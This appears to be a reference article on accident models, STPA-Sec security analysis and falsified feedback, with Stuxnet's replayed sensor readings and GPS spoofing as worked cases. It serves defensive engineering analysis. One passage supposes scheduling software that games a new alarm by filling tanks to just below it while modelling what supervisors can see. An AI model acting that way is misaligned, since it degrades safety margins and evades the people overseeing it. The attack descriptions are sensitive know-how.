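# Accident models that include intentional adversaries and goal-directed components

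## Accident models and what they assume about causes

An accident model is a general account of how losses happen. A loss is any outcome that the people responsible for a system consider unacceptable, such as deaths, damage or pollution. Engineers use an accident model to look for problems in a design, and investigators use one after a crash or an explosion, often without realizing it. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, a model's assumptions shape the steps of an analysis and therefore its results. In *Safety III*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2020) gives the example of an analyst who believes that operators cause accidents and so studies what the operators did.

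Most accident models were developed for equipment that breaks down and people who mean well. They are harder to apply to attackers, dishonest insiders and software that pursues a goal, though how much harder depends on the model. Most of the models engineers use belong to three families: chains of events, layered barriers, and control loops. A single industrial accident can illustrate all three.

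### The overfilled tank at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. An automatic gauge displayed the petrol level in the control room, with alarms set at three increasing levels. An independent switch above those levels was meant to sound a final alarm and shut the incoming pipelines automatically. At 03:05 the gauge stuck. The tank kept filling, but the reading stayed below the alarm levels, so no alarm sounded. The switch also failed. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof, and shortly after 06:00 the vapour exploded. More than 40 people were hurt, nobody died, and the fire lasted five days. This account follows *Buncefield*, the Competent Authority's report by the two British regulators that investigated the causes.

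### Chains of events

The oldest family of accident models treats an accident as a sequence in which each event causes the next. H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, pictured this sequence in 1931 as five falling dominoes. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) lists them: ancestry and social environment, worker fault, an unsafe act together with a physical hazard, the accident, and the damage or injury. Heinrich had reviewed 75,000 cases, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *Examining the foundation*, and blamed 88% of accidents on the unsafe acts of people. In his model, removing one domino prevents the injury, and he thought the third was the easiest to remove.

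A fault tree is a chain with branches. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and works down through "and" and "or" to the basic failures. For Tank 912, the top event is an overflow, which happens only if petrol keeps coming, the gauge raises no alarm, and the switch does not trip. The last condition has an "or" beneath it, since the switch may be broken or someone may have left it in its test position. The analyst then assigns probabilities to the basic failures. If the gauge and the switch were each dead during one delivery in a hundred (invented figures), both would be dead during one in ten thousand.

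That multiplication assumes that faults are random and independent. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, point out that the calculation is meaningful only if failures follow some probability distribution, and that software and people do not satisfy this. They add that each component must act the same when engineers examine it alone as it does in the whole system, a condition that matters a good deal for anything with a purpose of its own.

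Buncefield fits the arithmetic badly. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The switch's test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and the contractor's staff had left the padlock off, so chance had little to do with the switch's failure.

In an event-chain model, people appear as events, usually as mistakes. Investigators trace causes backward until they decide to stop, and Leveson observes that they often stop at an operator because it is hard to trace a chain back through a person. At Buncefield, an investigator could have stopped at the supervisor who missed that a tank's level reading had stopped changing. Going further back would have led to the display, which could show only one tank fully at a time and had Tank 912's window at or near the back of the stack.

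An analyst can write "saboteur disables the switch" in one of the model's boxes. It is much harder to say how probable that is, or to justify leaving the other boxes unchanged once the saboteur meets an obstacle.

### Barriers with holes

The psychologist James Reason proposed the Swiss cheese model in 1990. Each slice is a barrier between a danger and the people it could hurt, and each hole is a weakness in that barrier. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes holes that open and close at random, with harm following when they line up. The barriers at Tank 912 were the alarms, then the switch, then a concrete retaining wall (a bund) and a system of drains. The bund leaked at its joints, and polluted liquid reached the groundwater.

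Reason separated the active failures of front-line workers from latent failures, which arise earlier, in design and management. Buncefield had many latent failures. Throughput had risen fourfold since the late 1960s, and the defect log did not record the 14 gauge failures, so the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

Leveson dismisses the Swiss cheese model as the old linear chain of events drawn differently, with the same emphasis on worker error. She seems right about the logic, since the holes still have to line up in order. But her criticism is a little harsh on Reason, whose idea of latent failures gave analysts grounds to look beyond the worker. It is also somewhat unclear what people mean when they invoke the model. Perneger surveyed 85 health-care quality and safety professionals who said they knew it well, and only 26 of them recognised that an active error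 is one of the holes.

Perneger writes that the Swiss cheese model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". Some versions of the model include violations, where a worker knowingly breaks a rule. But an attacker, unlike a worker who skips a check to save time, may search for a hole in the next layer of defence. The probability that the holes line up by chance is then of little use to the analyst.

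### Control loops

Leveson's own model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as failures to enforce limits on behaviour. A broken part is only one possible cause of such a failure. Leveson and Thomas describe an accident in which it is hard to name a component that failed. In 2012 a Tupolev landed in Moscow so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches sensing weight on the wheels did not trigger, and the thrust reversers therefore stayed shut. The pilots, who expected the reversers to open as usual, applied high engine power to stop sooner, and the aircraft sped up and hit an embankment.

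The basic unit of STAMP is a feedback loop. Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, drew one for the tank, and its parts are these:

| Part | Role | At Tank 912 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Issues commands to keep something within limits | Control room supervisor |
| Process model | What the controller believes about the process | Which tanks are filling, and how full they are |
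| Command | The controller's instruction | Close the valve |
| Actuator | Carries out the command | The valve |
| Controlled process | What the controller acts on | The tank and the petrol flowing into it |
| Sensor | Measures the process | The level gauge |
| Feedback | Information returning to the controller | The level display and its alarms |

The failure began with a stuck gauge, which gave the supervisors false feedback. Their process model was therefore wrong, and they issued no command. Their other beliefs about the process were also unreliable. For example, nobody told them that the flow in the pipeline had risen from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

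The command path also had a gap. Elliott shows the supervisor sending the valve a command to close, but the Competent Authority found that the on-screen emergency stop button had never worked and that several supervisors did not know this. Unless the switch tripped, even a supervisor who knew the true level would have had no quick way to stop that pipeline in an emergency, and would have had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site.

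Several definitions depend on this loop. The losses were the injuries, the wrecked depot and the polluted groundwater. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings. In this accident the hazard was petrol escaping from a tank. The air around it was still, and the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across.

An unsafe control action is a command that creates a hazard by being given, withheld, mistimed, or applied for too long or too short a time. At Buncefield, the supervisor did not give the command to stop the delivery while Tank 912 was nearly full. This description includes the true state of the tank but not what the supervisor believed, because the belief is part of the explanation, called the loss scenario. A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action occurred, such as a stuck gauge, or why a safe command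 had no effect, such as a stop button that did not work.

A control structure is a diagram of stacked control loops. It shows who or what controls whom, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The supervisor controls the tank and is among the things the operations manager controls. The entries missing from the defect log were feedback that did not reach the operations manager.

STAMP attributes accidents to inadequate control. It treats random faults as one cause among several, and its analysis no longer requires independence. Its assumption that operators mean well is harder to spot. Leveson and Thomas insist that a control structure "does not assume obedience", so a pilot may ignore an instruction and a worker may send no report. Yet they give four general reasons for an unsafe command: a physical failure of the controller, a flawed way of deciding, a bad instruction from another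 controller, and a wrong process model. The list has no separate entry for a controller that knows the true state and prefers the loss. An analyst can classify this case as a flawed way of deciding, and the handbook does ask whether an adversary could have planted such a flaw, but the word "flawed" still suggests something that its owner would want to repair.

### Five sources of harm

Suppose that the depot adds a second gauge to the tank, with its own alarm. The effect depends on where the harm comes from.

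If a gauge sticks because of random faults, adding a second gauge doesn't change how often the first one sticks. The second gauge detects the cases that the first one misses, unless a shared cause disables both.

Honest error is a less clear case, because people do adjust to defences. The Buncefield supervisors relied on the alarms to control filling, and when space was short they sometimes let the level pass the highest of the three alarms. Another alarm might encourage them to do this more. But they were not trying to defeat the alarms, and the contractor's staff who left off the padlock gained nothing by it. Better instructions would probably have been enough.

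Automation that follows a bad design repeats its errors. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, another case in Leveson and Thomas, treated a false signal from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Given the same signals, it would do so again, whatever engineers had added elsewhere. Such behaviour may surprise engineers, but it does not change while they look for it, and a correction continues to work.

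Unlike a faulty component, an adaptive adversary observes the defences and chooses a target, method or time accordingly. In June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and seven partner agencies warned that attackers were breaking into automatic tank gauges, the kind of instrument that stuck at Buncefield, and modifying them. They could alter tank volumes and disable alerts. If the operator adds a second gauge, an intruder can falsify both, pick a tank that has only one, or wait until the new gauge is out for repair. Insiders already have some of the access an intruder needs. At Buncefield everyone in the control room could change the alarm settings, though the Competent Authority found no sign that this played any part in the accident.

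The fifth source is a goal-directed component, a part of the system that chooses actions for their expected effect on an outcome it favours. It need not be hostile. With overtime, the Buncefield supervisors worked up to 84 hours in seven days. Management tried to recruit another supervisor, which was a defence against fatigue, but the supervisors resisted because it would have cut their income.

Scheduling software can do something similar if it scores its plans by the volume of fuel delivered. Once a new alarm starts to interrupt deliveries, the best-scoring plan may be to fill every tank to just below the alarm level, which leaves no room for a late change in flow. The software's behaviour is strategic if it also takes into account what the supervisors can see and how they will react.

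Adversaries and goal-directed components can shift in this way because both choose actions by their expected results, and a defence alters the results. They take the action with the highest expected value, and a new defence can change which action that is. A sticking gauge makes no such choice, so its failure rate can go into a fault tree as a fixed number. The shift is not certain, because an attacker who does not know about the second gauge carries on as before, and a good enough defence may leave nothing worth trying.

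### Safety and security

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security by intent. World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* reports a typical version from the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which nuclear safety concentrates on preventing accidents and nuclear security on protecting against malicious acts. As a result, safety and security tend to have separate teams with separate vocabularies.

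The Buncefield accident shows how a hazard can be missed when safety and security are treated separately. A padlock was needed to keep the last safety barrier working, but the contractor's staff apparently left it off because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering.

Leveson defines safety more broadly, as freedom from losses from any cause, which makes security a part of safety. The losses that Leveson and Thomas list include leaks of sensitive information as well as deaths and damage. To cover security, their analysis of a control loop changes only in the last step, where the analyst also asks how an adversary could interfere with the commands and feedback. STPA-Sec, the security extension of their method, is based on this addition.

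Attacks on tank gauges make a fair case for the wider definition. *Why the Iranian Gas Station Exploits Mark a Kinetic Turning Point* (Sivesind, 2026) describes break-ins at American petrol stations in which the attackers changed the displayed fuel quantities but not the fuel. To someone reading the screen, this is the same fault as the stuck gauge at Buncefield, and an independent measurement of the level would expose either one. Leveson concludes that it does not matter whether a wrong process model has an intentional cause. This is hard to dispute for the control loop on the night of the loss. It is debatable whether it also holds for the choice of defences, since an attacker, unlike a stuck gauge, can look for another tank.

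## Finding attack scenarios with STPA-Sec

STPA-Sec extends STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which applies the STAMP model to a system that has not yet had an accident. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec to shift attention from threats to the system structure that lets them succeed. Young and Leveson thought that security teams started arguing about attackers too early. Defenders know which losses they cannot accept, but little about who will attack them or how. An STPA-Sec analysis therefore starts with the losses and considers the attacker only in its fourth and last step.

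Leveson's example of an aircraft's wheel brakes shows what the analyst writes down along the way.

### From losses to unsafe commands

The first step produces a short list of losses and another of hazards. For an airliner, the losses would include deaths, injuries and damage to the aircraft. Leveson gives three hazards for braking on the ground: the aircraft may slow down too little after landing, during a rejected takeoff or while taxiing; it may brake unevenly and turn towards other objects; or it may brake during takeoff after V1, the point past which continuing is safer than stopping. The analyst notes which losses each hazard can lead to.

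Leveson treats the security term "vulnerability" as practically equivalent to "hazard". *A STAMP-based ontology approach to support safety and security analyses* (Pereira, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) instead uses it for a cause of an unsafe command, such as a missing integrity check, which belongs to the fourth step. A team of safety and security people should agree on the word's meaning before writing anything.

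In the second step the analyst draws the control structure. Leveson puts the flight crew at the top, the brake system control unit below them, and the wheel brakes at the bottom. The control unit is a computer that contains an automatic brake controller and a hydraulic controller. Pilots are busy at touchdown, so they can arm the automatic brake in advance. They can also switch the computer off, or brake directly through the hydraulics. The feedback includes the wheel speed, a signal that the aircraft is on the ground, and a fault indication for the crew.

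In the third step, the analyst reviews the commands and lists the unsafe control actions. Leveson's main entry is that the automatic brake does not command braking during the landing roll, although the crew have armed it. The entry includes the controller, the command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, the context, and the resulting hazard. Other entries might be that the same controller brakes after V1, brakes too late, or releases the brakes too soon.

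Nothing in the analysis so far refers to an attacker. The entry for the automatic brake is the same whether a sensor has failed or a saboteur has cut its wire. Security does affect the list of losses, though. If the list contains only deaths and damage, the analyst will find only attacks that cause them and will miss the theft of flight data.

### Why the brake does not act

In the fourth step, the analyst explains each unsafe control action with loss scenarios. For the automatic brake, Leveson begins with accidental causes. The computer may wrongly register that the aircraft has stopped, because the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working. It may also wrongly register that the aircraft is still in the air, because no sign of touchdown has arrived. On a wet runway, the wheels can skim over the water without turning fast enough. Filtering can delay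 the wheel-speed signal, a crosswind landing can produce conflicting indications, and a sensor or switch can break.

Leveson then revisits the same scenarios to ask how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read the information in them. An adversary could send false feedback that shows a low wheel speed, delay the true speed by flooding a link with traffic (a denial-of-service attack), block the true signal, or cut the power to the sensors. In each case the computer reaches the same wrong conclusion as it can on a wet runway, and withholds the command.

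False feedback is only one way for the loop to go wrong. According to Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, practitioners found the scenario step ad hoc compared with the step before it. Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, now sorts scenarios into four classes by the part of the loop at fault. They fit the brake example as follows:

| Part at fault | What happens | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
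|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Signals are correct, but the computer does not command braking | Design error in the software | Someone has altered the software |
| Feedback | The aircraft is rolling, but the signals do not show it | Wet runway, filtering delay, broken sensor | Spoofed, delayed or blocked wheel speed |
| Command path | The computer commands braking, but the brakes do not close | An earlier command selected an alternate mode that bypasses the computer; a pump failed | An adversary injects the command that selects the alternate mode |
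| Controlled process | The brakes close, but the aircraft does not slow | Wheels slide on water | Someone has tampered with the brake linings |

The controller row and the brake linings are illustrations, and the other causes come from Leveson. She treats people the same way as equipment. For example, the crew may leave a faulty brake computer on because their procedures do not include switching it off when the fault indication appears.

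The analyst then turns each scenario into a requirement, often just by reversing it. For the wet runway scenario, a requirement might be that the computer can recognise a landing without relying on wheel speed.

### What the extensions add

Several researchers have found STPA-Sec too thin on security. One complaint is that it can miss eavesdropping, because an eavesdropper changes no commands or feedback and the control loop can work perfectly while someone copies the data passing through it. Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, therefore replace the control structure with a data-flow diagram, in which boxes are functions, such as encrypting or transmitting data, and arrows are the data that pass between them. For each function, the analyst asks what happens if it does not run, runs under bad conditions, or takes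 too long. The causes may lie in the function itself, its inputs, the way other functions call it, the computing resources, or the links.

Yu et al. tried both versions on a Bluetooth system that unlocks a car from a phone. With data flows, they found that the phone might skip the encryption and report success, use a forged key, or run a maliciously altered algorithm. Plain STPA-Sec gave one scenario that covered all three, in which someone had modified the phone's software. The data-flow version therefore locates the problem more precisely, though plain STPA-Sec makes it easier to track what the user was trying to do.

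Their example is less convincing on secrecy, because the plain analysis also found leaked passwords and an eavesdropper. It found them because the researchers had already put leaked information on the list of vulnerabilities that both analyses shared. An analyst using the plain method may be able to find many of the secrecy problems it would otherwise miss by listing leaked information as a vulnerability in the first step.

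In STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues published in 2017, the analyst maps the abstract control structure onto the real equipment that attackers break into. "Wheel speed" is a single arrow on the diagram, but on an aircraft it might involve a sensor, a cable, a data network and some software. The method also treats security as a goal in its own right, even where no accident could follow. Howard (2019), in *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety*, objects that some of its techniques need a final design or a working system, by which time changes are expensive.

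Howard developed another extension, SE-STPA, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton. An earlier version introduced security at the causal step, much as STPA-Sec does. This had limited success in a case study of smart electricity meters, because the analyst had to think about ordinary loss of control and malicious manipulation at the same time. The final version has a separate step for adversaries, straight after the analyst identifies the unsafe control actions. The analyst describes each adversary's resources and intent, marks "manipulation points" on the controllers and the links between them, and assigns each adversary as many points as its capabilities justify. For a fleet of drones, the adversaries were nation states, activists, curious individuals, and people who do harm unintentionally.

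SE-STPA also includes a check on the requirements. STPA analysts mostly rely on experts to judge whether a requirement will work, but two requirements can contradict each other, and engineers may have built around both before anyone notices. Howard tests the requirements by writing them into a mathematical model in Event-B notation, which takes expertise in formal methods. SE-STPA's overall benefit is also unclear, because Howard left a direct comparison with other combined methods to future work.

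### Does it matter whether someone meant it?

Leveson also argues that intent hardly matters when choosing defences. An explosion at a chemical plant does the same harm whether it is deliberate or accidental, and she argues that the same controls can prevent both. One of her examples is Stuxnet, malware that made Iranian centrifuges spin too fast. A mechanical limiter would hold the speed down whether the bad command came from an attack or a software bug.

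She and Young also argue on practical grounds that the intent behind a loss may never become known, and that a defence tuned to one attacker may fail against another, even a less skilled one. They still want the analyst to consider intent, but late in the analysis. Carnegie Mellon University's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026) makes the claim more cautiously, saying that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and that fixing those flaws "may prevent both".

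The wheel brakes are a fair test of this. Suppose the engineers are worried about losing the wheel-speed signal and rely on the crew to brake directly through the hydraulics. If direct braking works without the data network, and the adversary can reach only the network, this defence covers both accidents and attacks. A second wheel-speed sensor on the same network would mainly help with accidents, because an intruder could falsify both readings, as with a second tank gauge. So Leveson's claim holds for controls beyond the adversary's reach, and the analyst has to ask what the adversary can reach to identify them.

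Another difficulty is that an adversary may be able to choose which landing to attack. An accidental loss of the signal will usually happen on an ordinary landing, when the runway is long and the crew have time to notice and brake for themselves. Suppose, using invented figures, that the signal drops out on one landing in 100,000 and that one landing in 1,000 leaves no room for late braking. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 100 million landings. An adversary who can choose will wait for a short, wet runway. Leveson's partial reply is that the definition of a hazard already allows for worst-case conditions, so the analyst should have considered the short runway anyway. The scenario is on the list in either case, but the adversary's freedom to choose affects how much protection against it is justified.

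Combinations of causes are harder for the analyst to address. Most of her brake scenarios have one cause each, but an adversary could block the wheel-speed signal and also suppress the fault indication that would prompt the crew to take over. A thorough analyst might list both separately, but each would look tolerable, because an alert crew can make up for a lost signal and a missing fault indication does no harm while the brakes work. Howard's manipulation points at least give the analyst a way to consider such pairs, since a capable adversary can manipulate several points.

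Leveson seems right that many of the best controls are the same for accidental and intentional causes, but she probably underestimates how much extra thought the attacker requires.

### Evidence that the method finds more

There is a lot of evidence that STPA finds more than older methods, but its quality varies and little of it concerns attacks. Leveson counts about a hundred comparisons, some of them experiments and some done by companies on their own systems, and says that the system-theoretic approach was superior in every one. The *STPA Primer* has a chapter on such comparisons. A perfect record is a bit hard to interpret, because the method may be that much better, but the people who run these comparisons may also tend to favour STPA, or they may count scenarios, which gives an advantage to whichever method produces the most.

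Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, give enough detail for a reader to judge. They compared STPA with fault trees and with FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis), in which the analyst lists the ways each component can fail. Their 21 participants were students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. The systems were a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time, with two hours of training and up to two hours of work. The task was to write safety requirements for the software. These are the averages:

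| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA was significantly more effective than both FMEA (p = 0.021) and fault trees (p = 0.001). It also took significantly longer, but the groups found about a third more requirements with STPA than with FMEA in about a quarter more time.

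Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the measure in the top row "recall", which normally means the proportion of the right answers that someone finds. Here the three shares add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of everything the groups wrote down. If so, a group that wrote more would score higher, even if it missed the most important requirement. The experiment was small, with three group results for each method. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and none of their tasks involved an attacker.

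Pereira and colleagues tested STPA-Sec with only two engineers. Both received the same 60 hazardous commands for a portable device that sends flight plans, databases and software to an aircraft. One engineer used STPA-Sec alone and identified 47 threat scenarios, but found none for 16 of the commands. The other, who also had a tool that listed types of attack and the causes each could produce, identified 78 scenarios and covered every command. Of the 31 extra scenarios, 12 involved tampering with the system, nine denial of service, five spoofing and five eavesdropping.

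Each side had only one engineer, so the difference may partly reflect the people. The counts also include some unintentional mistakes, such as a pilot not knowing that an outdated flight plan needs replacing. Still, the engineer without the tool attributed some of the omissions to unfamiliarity with the type of attack. The usefulness of Leveson's extra question about adversaries therefore seems limited by what the person answering it knows about attacks.

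Leveson and Young announced a more direct test, a formal comparison between STPA-Sec and real red teams (specialists who play the attacker), due for completion by spring 2014. No result seems to have appeared. Seven years later, Yu et al. reviewed uses of STPA-Sec and listed case studies of a gas turbine, a space system, drones and mining equipment. The only comparison they listed was with another analysis method, on software updates for cars.

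Thomas lists 14 example projects that used the four classes of scenario, and reports that each found critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. This is encouraging, but a second analysis with almost any method might also have found some.

### How an analysis goes wrong

The worst mistake is probably to leave out a controller, because the analyst only examines commands that are on the diagram. Leveson's simplified brake diagram stops at the flight crew. On a real aircraft, maintenance staff would also load software into the brake computer. If the diagram omits them, it has no command to install software, so the analysis will include no scenario in which someone has tampered with that software. Pereira and colleagues did include maintenance staff, and found several scenarios in which they unknowingly install altered software. At Buncefield, an analyst who left out the contractor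 who serviced the switch would have missed the padlock.

Analysts can also find more scenarios than they can examine. Crossing the 60 commands in the study by Pereira and colleagues with the four classes of scenario and the tool's seven types of attack would give 1,680 combinations, even without considering two attacks at once. *Technique for Managing STPA Results in Physical Security Applications* (Sandt and Williams, 2022) lists the volume of output and the lack of any way to prioritise it among STPA's limitations. Yu et al. say much the same about their own version. A team with a fixed budget that works through the commands in order will stop when the money runs out, whichever commands remain.

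Thomas suggests working from the top down. The analyst first writes one broad scenario for each class, such as "the aircraft is rolling, but the signals do not show it", and looks for a solution at that level before listing detailed causes. If the crew can always brake without the data network, the team may not need to list every way of falsifying a message on it. The classes also provide a stopping rule, since a reviewer can check that each unsafe control action has scenarios in all four classes, with causes that involve a failure and causes that do not. However, the extra rules take longer to teach, and the stopping rule covers only the commands that the analysts have drawn, so it does not help with a missing controller.

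Howard notes that STPA relies heavily on experts, and that in some industries few people understand both the software and the physical process well enough to explain how an attack on one would affect the other. After auditing a government project, Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, advised teams to consider training and an experienced facilitator. For projects where the consequences are serious, they would require certified practitioners, a written plan, and formal sign-off by the lead STPA engineer.

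## Checking whether feedback can be falsified

Several of the wheel-brake scenarios depended on false feedback. STAMP analysts speak of a process model inconsistency when a controller's process model no longer matches the real process. A worn sensor can cause one, and so can a person who wants the controller to do the wrong thing. An analyst can look for openings for such a person in four steps:

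1. List each belief that the controller acts on.
2. Trace each belief to the channels that supply it, including sensors, cables, networks, software and stored data.
3. For each channel, write down who could alter what it carries, including maintenance staff and suppliers.
4. Look for a physical measurement of the same quantity that none of those people can also alter.

Airliner navigation shows why the tracing matters. Signals from navigation satellites are very weak when they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out with false ones, a practice called spoofing. Crews flying near conflict zones in the Middle East and around the Black Sea have regularly encountered it since about 2023. A spoofed receiver keeps working, but the precise position it calculates is wrong.

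The crew's belief about their position comes partly from the satellite receiver. The terrain warning system typically looks up the same satellite position in a stored map, so its warnings are less independent than they seem. A spoofed aircraft over open sea can receive a warning to pull up, and a crew who check that warning against the navigation display may be comparing the false position with itself. If the false position is over flat land, the system may also fail to warn of a real mountain. Crews who have had several false warnings may be slower to act on a true one.

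In the fourth step, the analyst needs to look at how the instruments are connected, not just at what they are called. A radio altimeter bounces a signal off the ground and needs no satellites, but it measures only the aircraft's height above the ground. Inertial sensors work out position from the aircraft's own movements and need no outside signal, but their errors grow over time, and many aircraft use the satellite position to correct them. If the false position has entered that correction, the inertial position is no longer independent.

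The steps also work when the controller is an organisation and the channel is a report. For example, a regulator may depend on test results that the regulated company produces itself.

### Missing, noisy and plausible feedback

Missing feedback is usually the easiest to detect, because the controller can raise an alarm when no reading has arrived for a set time. Noisy feedback scatters around the true value, and engineers can average it, reject impossible readings or compare two sensors. When feedback is deliberately plausible, someone has chosen the readings to pass these checks.

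An accidental fault can also produce plausible readings and badly mislead automation. The stuck gauge at Buncefield displayed a reasonable level, but a simple test would have exposed the fault, because the reading stayed flat while petrol was flowing in. An intruder who knew about that test would have sent a slowly rising level instead. *False data injection attacks in control systems* describes an adversary who takes over some of the sensors and designs readings that make the system unstable without triggering its failure detector.

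### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

The best-documented case of feedback faked to look plausible is Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed, in groups of 164 called cascades. The centrifuges' rotors often broke, so Iran had built a protection system to keep a cascade running by closing valves around any vibrating centrifuge and opening an exhaust valve if the gas pressure rose too far.

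Ralph Langner, whose laboratory took the code apart, describes two separate attacks. This is how they looked from different parts of the control loop, according to Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*:

| | Pressure attack | Speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the malware did | Closed valves so that gas could enter the cascade but not leave | Sent its own speed commands to the motors |
| What the centrifuges did | Filled with gas, which strained the rotors | Ran at 84,600 rpm instead of 63,000 for 15 minutes; about a month later, slowed to 120 rpm and sped up again |
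| What operators could see | 21 seconds of recorded normal readings, in a loop | The speed from just before the attack |
| What protective equipment did | Kept the exhaust valves closed, because the pressure read as normal | Continued to work, and could isolate a centrifuge whose rotor cracked |

The pressure attack came first. Someone submitted a sample of its code to an antivirus website in 2007, but nobody understood it at the time. The malware sat inside the industrial controller, between the plant's own program and the sensors and valves. When conditions were right, it recorded sensor values for 21 seconds and then replayed them for as long as the attack lasted. The operators' screens, the alarm software and the plant's program all received the recording. The program kept running, but its commands no longer had any effect.

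The exhaust valves were a harder problem for the attackers because each one had a separate pressure controller. Langner suspects that the malware changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure would register as normal.

The malware kept monitoring the real condition of the centrifuges, probably through the vibration sensors, and stopped the attack before the damage became catastrophic. Destroying hundreds of centrifuges at once would have prompted an investigation that found the cause. Langner infers that the attackers wanted rotors to wear out early and the plant to seem unreliable. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes an estimate that hiding the attack took well over half of the development cost.

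The speed attack, which followed in 2009, was much cruder. The malware suspended the plant's program for up to an hour. Display software would have read the rotor speed from the controller's memory, which nothing updated while the program was suspended. The frozen reading was enough to hide the attack because rotor speed is normally constant. Langner says most accounts of Stuxnet wrongly attribute the 21-second replay to this attack.

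Workers in the hall might have noticed the speed attack by ear if they had taken off their ear protection, since 164 centrifuges sound noticeably different as they slow almost to a stop. Listening is an unusual form of independent physical measurement, but it meets the requirement in the fourth step because the malware could not falsify the sound.

How much damage the attacks did is unclear. Langner notes that nobody outside knows how many controllers were infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

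### Was the controller deceived?

In Young and Leveson's simpler account, the automatic controller registered the centrifuges as spinning more slowly than they were, so it commanded more speed and damaged them. Leveson (2019) repeats this account in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* as an example of a wrong process model.

Langner's account does not fit this simpler story. In the speed attack, the malware took over from the plant's program and sent the commands itself. The false feedback kept people from noticing and stepping in, but it did not cause the unsafe command. In Thomas's classes of scenario, the simpler story is a feedback problem, while Langner's is mainly a controller problem, because attackers had altered the controller's software. STPA-Sec can represent both, but an analyst who believed the simpler story would concentrate on protecting the speed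 sensor, and an accurate sensor would not have stopped the malware from sending its commands.

Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* recommends a mechanical limiter and an analogue speed gauge. The recommendation of a limiter is more reliable than the story. A limiter set slightly above 63,000 rpm would have prevented the rise to 84,600 in either version, because it acts on the rotor and not on anyone's information about the rotor. That rise would have increased the stress in the rotor by about 80%, since stress grows with the square of speed. Engineers have since developed related devices for other machines. *Communications of the ACM* describes sacrificial mechanical parts that break when a turbine or pump runs too fast, so that the machine stops without being wrecked.

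However, a limiter would not have stopped the rest of what Langner describes. The centrifuges never exceeded their maximum speed when the malware slowed them to 120 rpm, but a rotor can break each time it passes through certain speeds at which it vibrates. In the pressure attack, the malware did not change the speed. An analogue gauge wired directly to the rotors could have shown the slowdown to anyone watching it, but not the pressure. To protect against the pressure attack, the plant would have needed a comparable device on the gas side, such as a relief valve that opens mechanically and has no calibration for software to change.

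The problem is that Leveson's example lists only one hazard, centrifuges spinning too fast. The limiter deals with that hazard well, but the attackers had at least three ways to damage a rotor, and had written the pressure attack before they tried speed. A limiter alone might have led them to return to the pressure attack.

### The CAST analysis of Stuxnet

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the method based on STAMP for explaining a loss that has already happened. Nourian and Madnick (2015), in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems*, applied it to Stuxnet to find out whether designers could have foreseen the attack. They used eight steps:

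1. Define the system and its hazards.
2. Find the constraints and requirements that address the hazards.
3. Draw the control structure.
4. Identify events that could have led to the loss.
5. Look for insufficient control at each level.
6. Analyse how the control loops affect each other.
7. Consider outside influences and changes over time.
8. Recommend changes to the design.

Some researchers have widened "hazard" to include states that are safe but unwanted, such as a centrifuge running at a permitted speed that no operator requested. This is useful because an attacker can do harm while staying inside the safety limits.

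Their analysis begins with five broad threats. Controllers receive false results, the equipment obeys the malware instead of the operators, the malware conceals this, nobody can see what the centrifuges are really doing, and results arrive late. Stuxnet did not use delay, although it was in a position to. Nourian and Madnick then examined the control loops. They found sixteen, concentrated on the five that contributed most, and listed 35 more specific threats. These fall into five groups:

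- Components do not verify their inputs and outputs.
- They do not verify who sent a command or who received it.
- Nobody predicts the effects that one control loop has on another.
- Nobody verifies that the software is authentic.
- The links between components are not secure.

The recommendations follow from this list. Components should prove their identity to each other and communicate over secure links. Local devices, independent of the main chain of control, should check results close to the equipment. Another module should simulate each requested operation and compare the simulation with the reported results.

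The independent local checks seem the most valuable of these. Proof of identity helps against someone who injects messages on the network, but at Natanz the malware had taken over the controller, and an infected controller may be able to authenticate false readings with its genuine key. Comparison with a simulation won't expose a recording of normal readings if the operators have requested normal operation, because the simulation will predict normal readings too.

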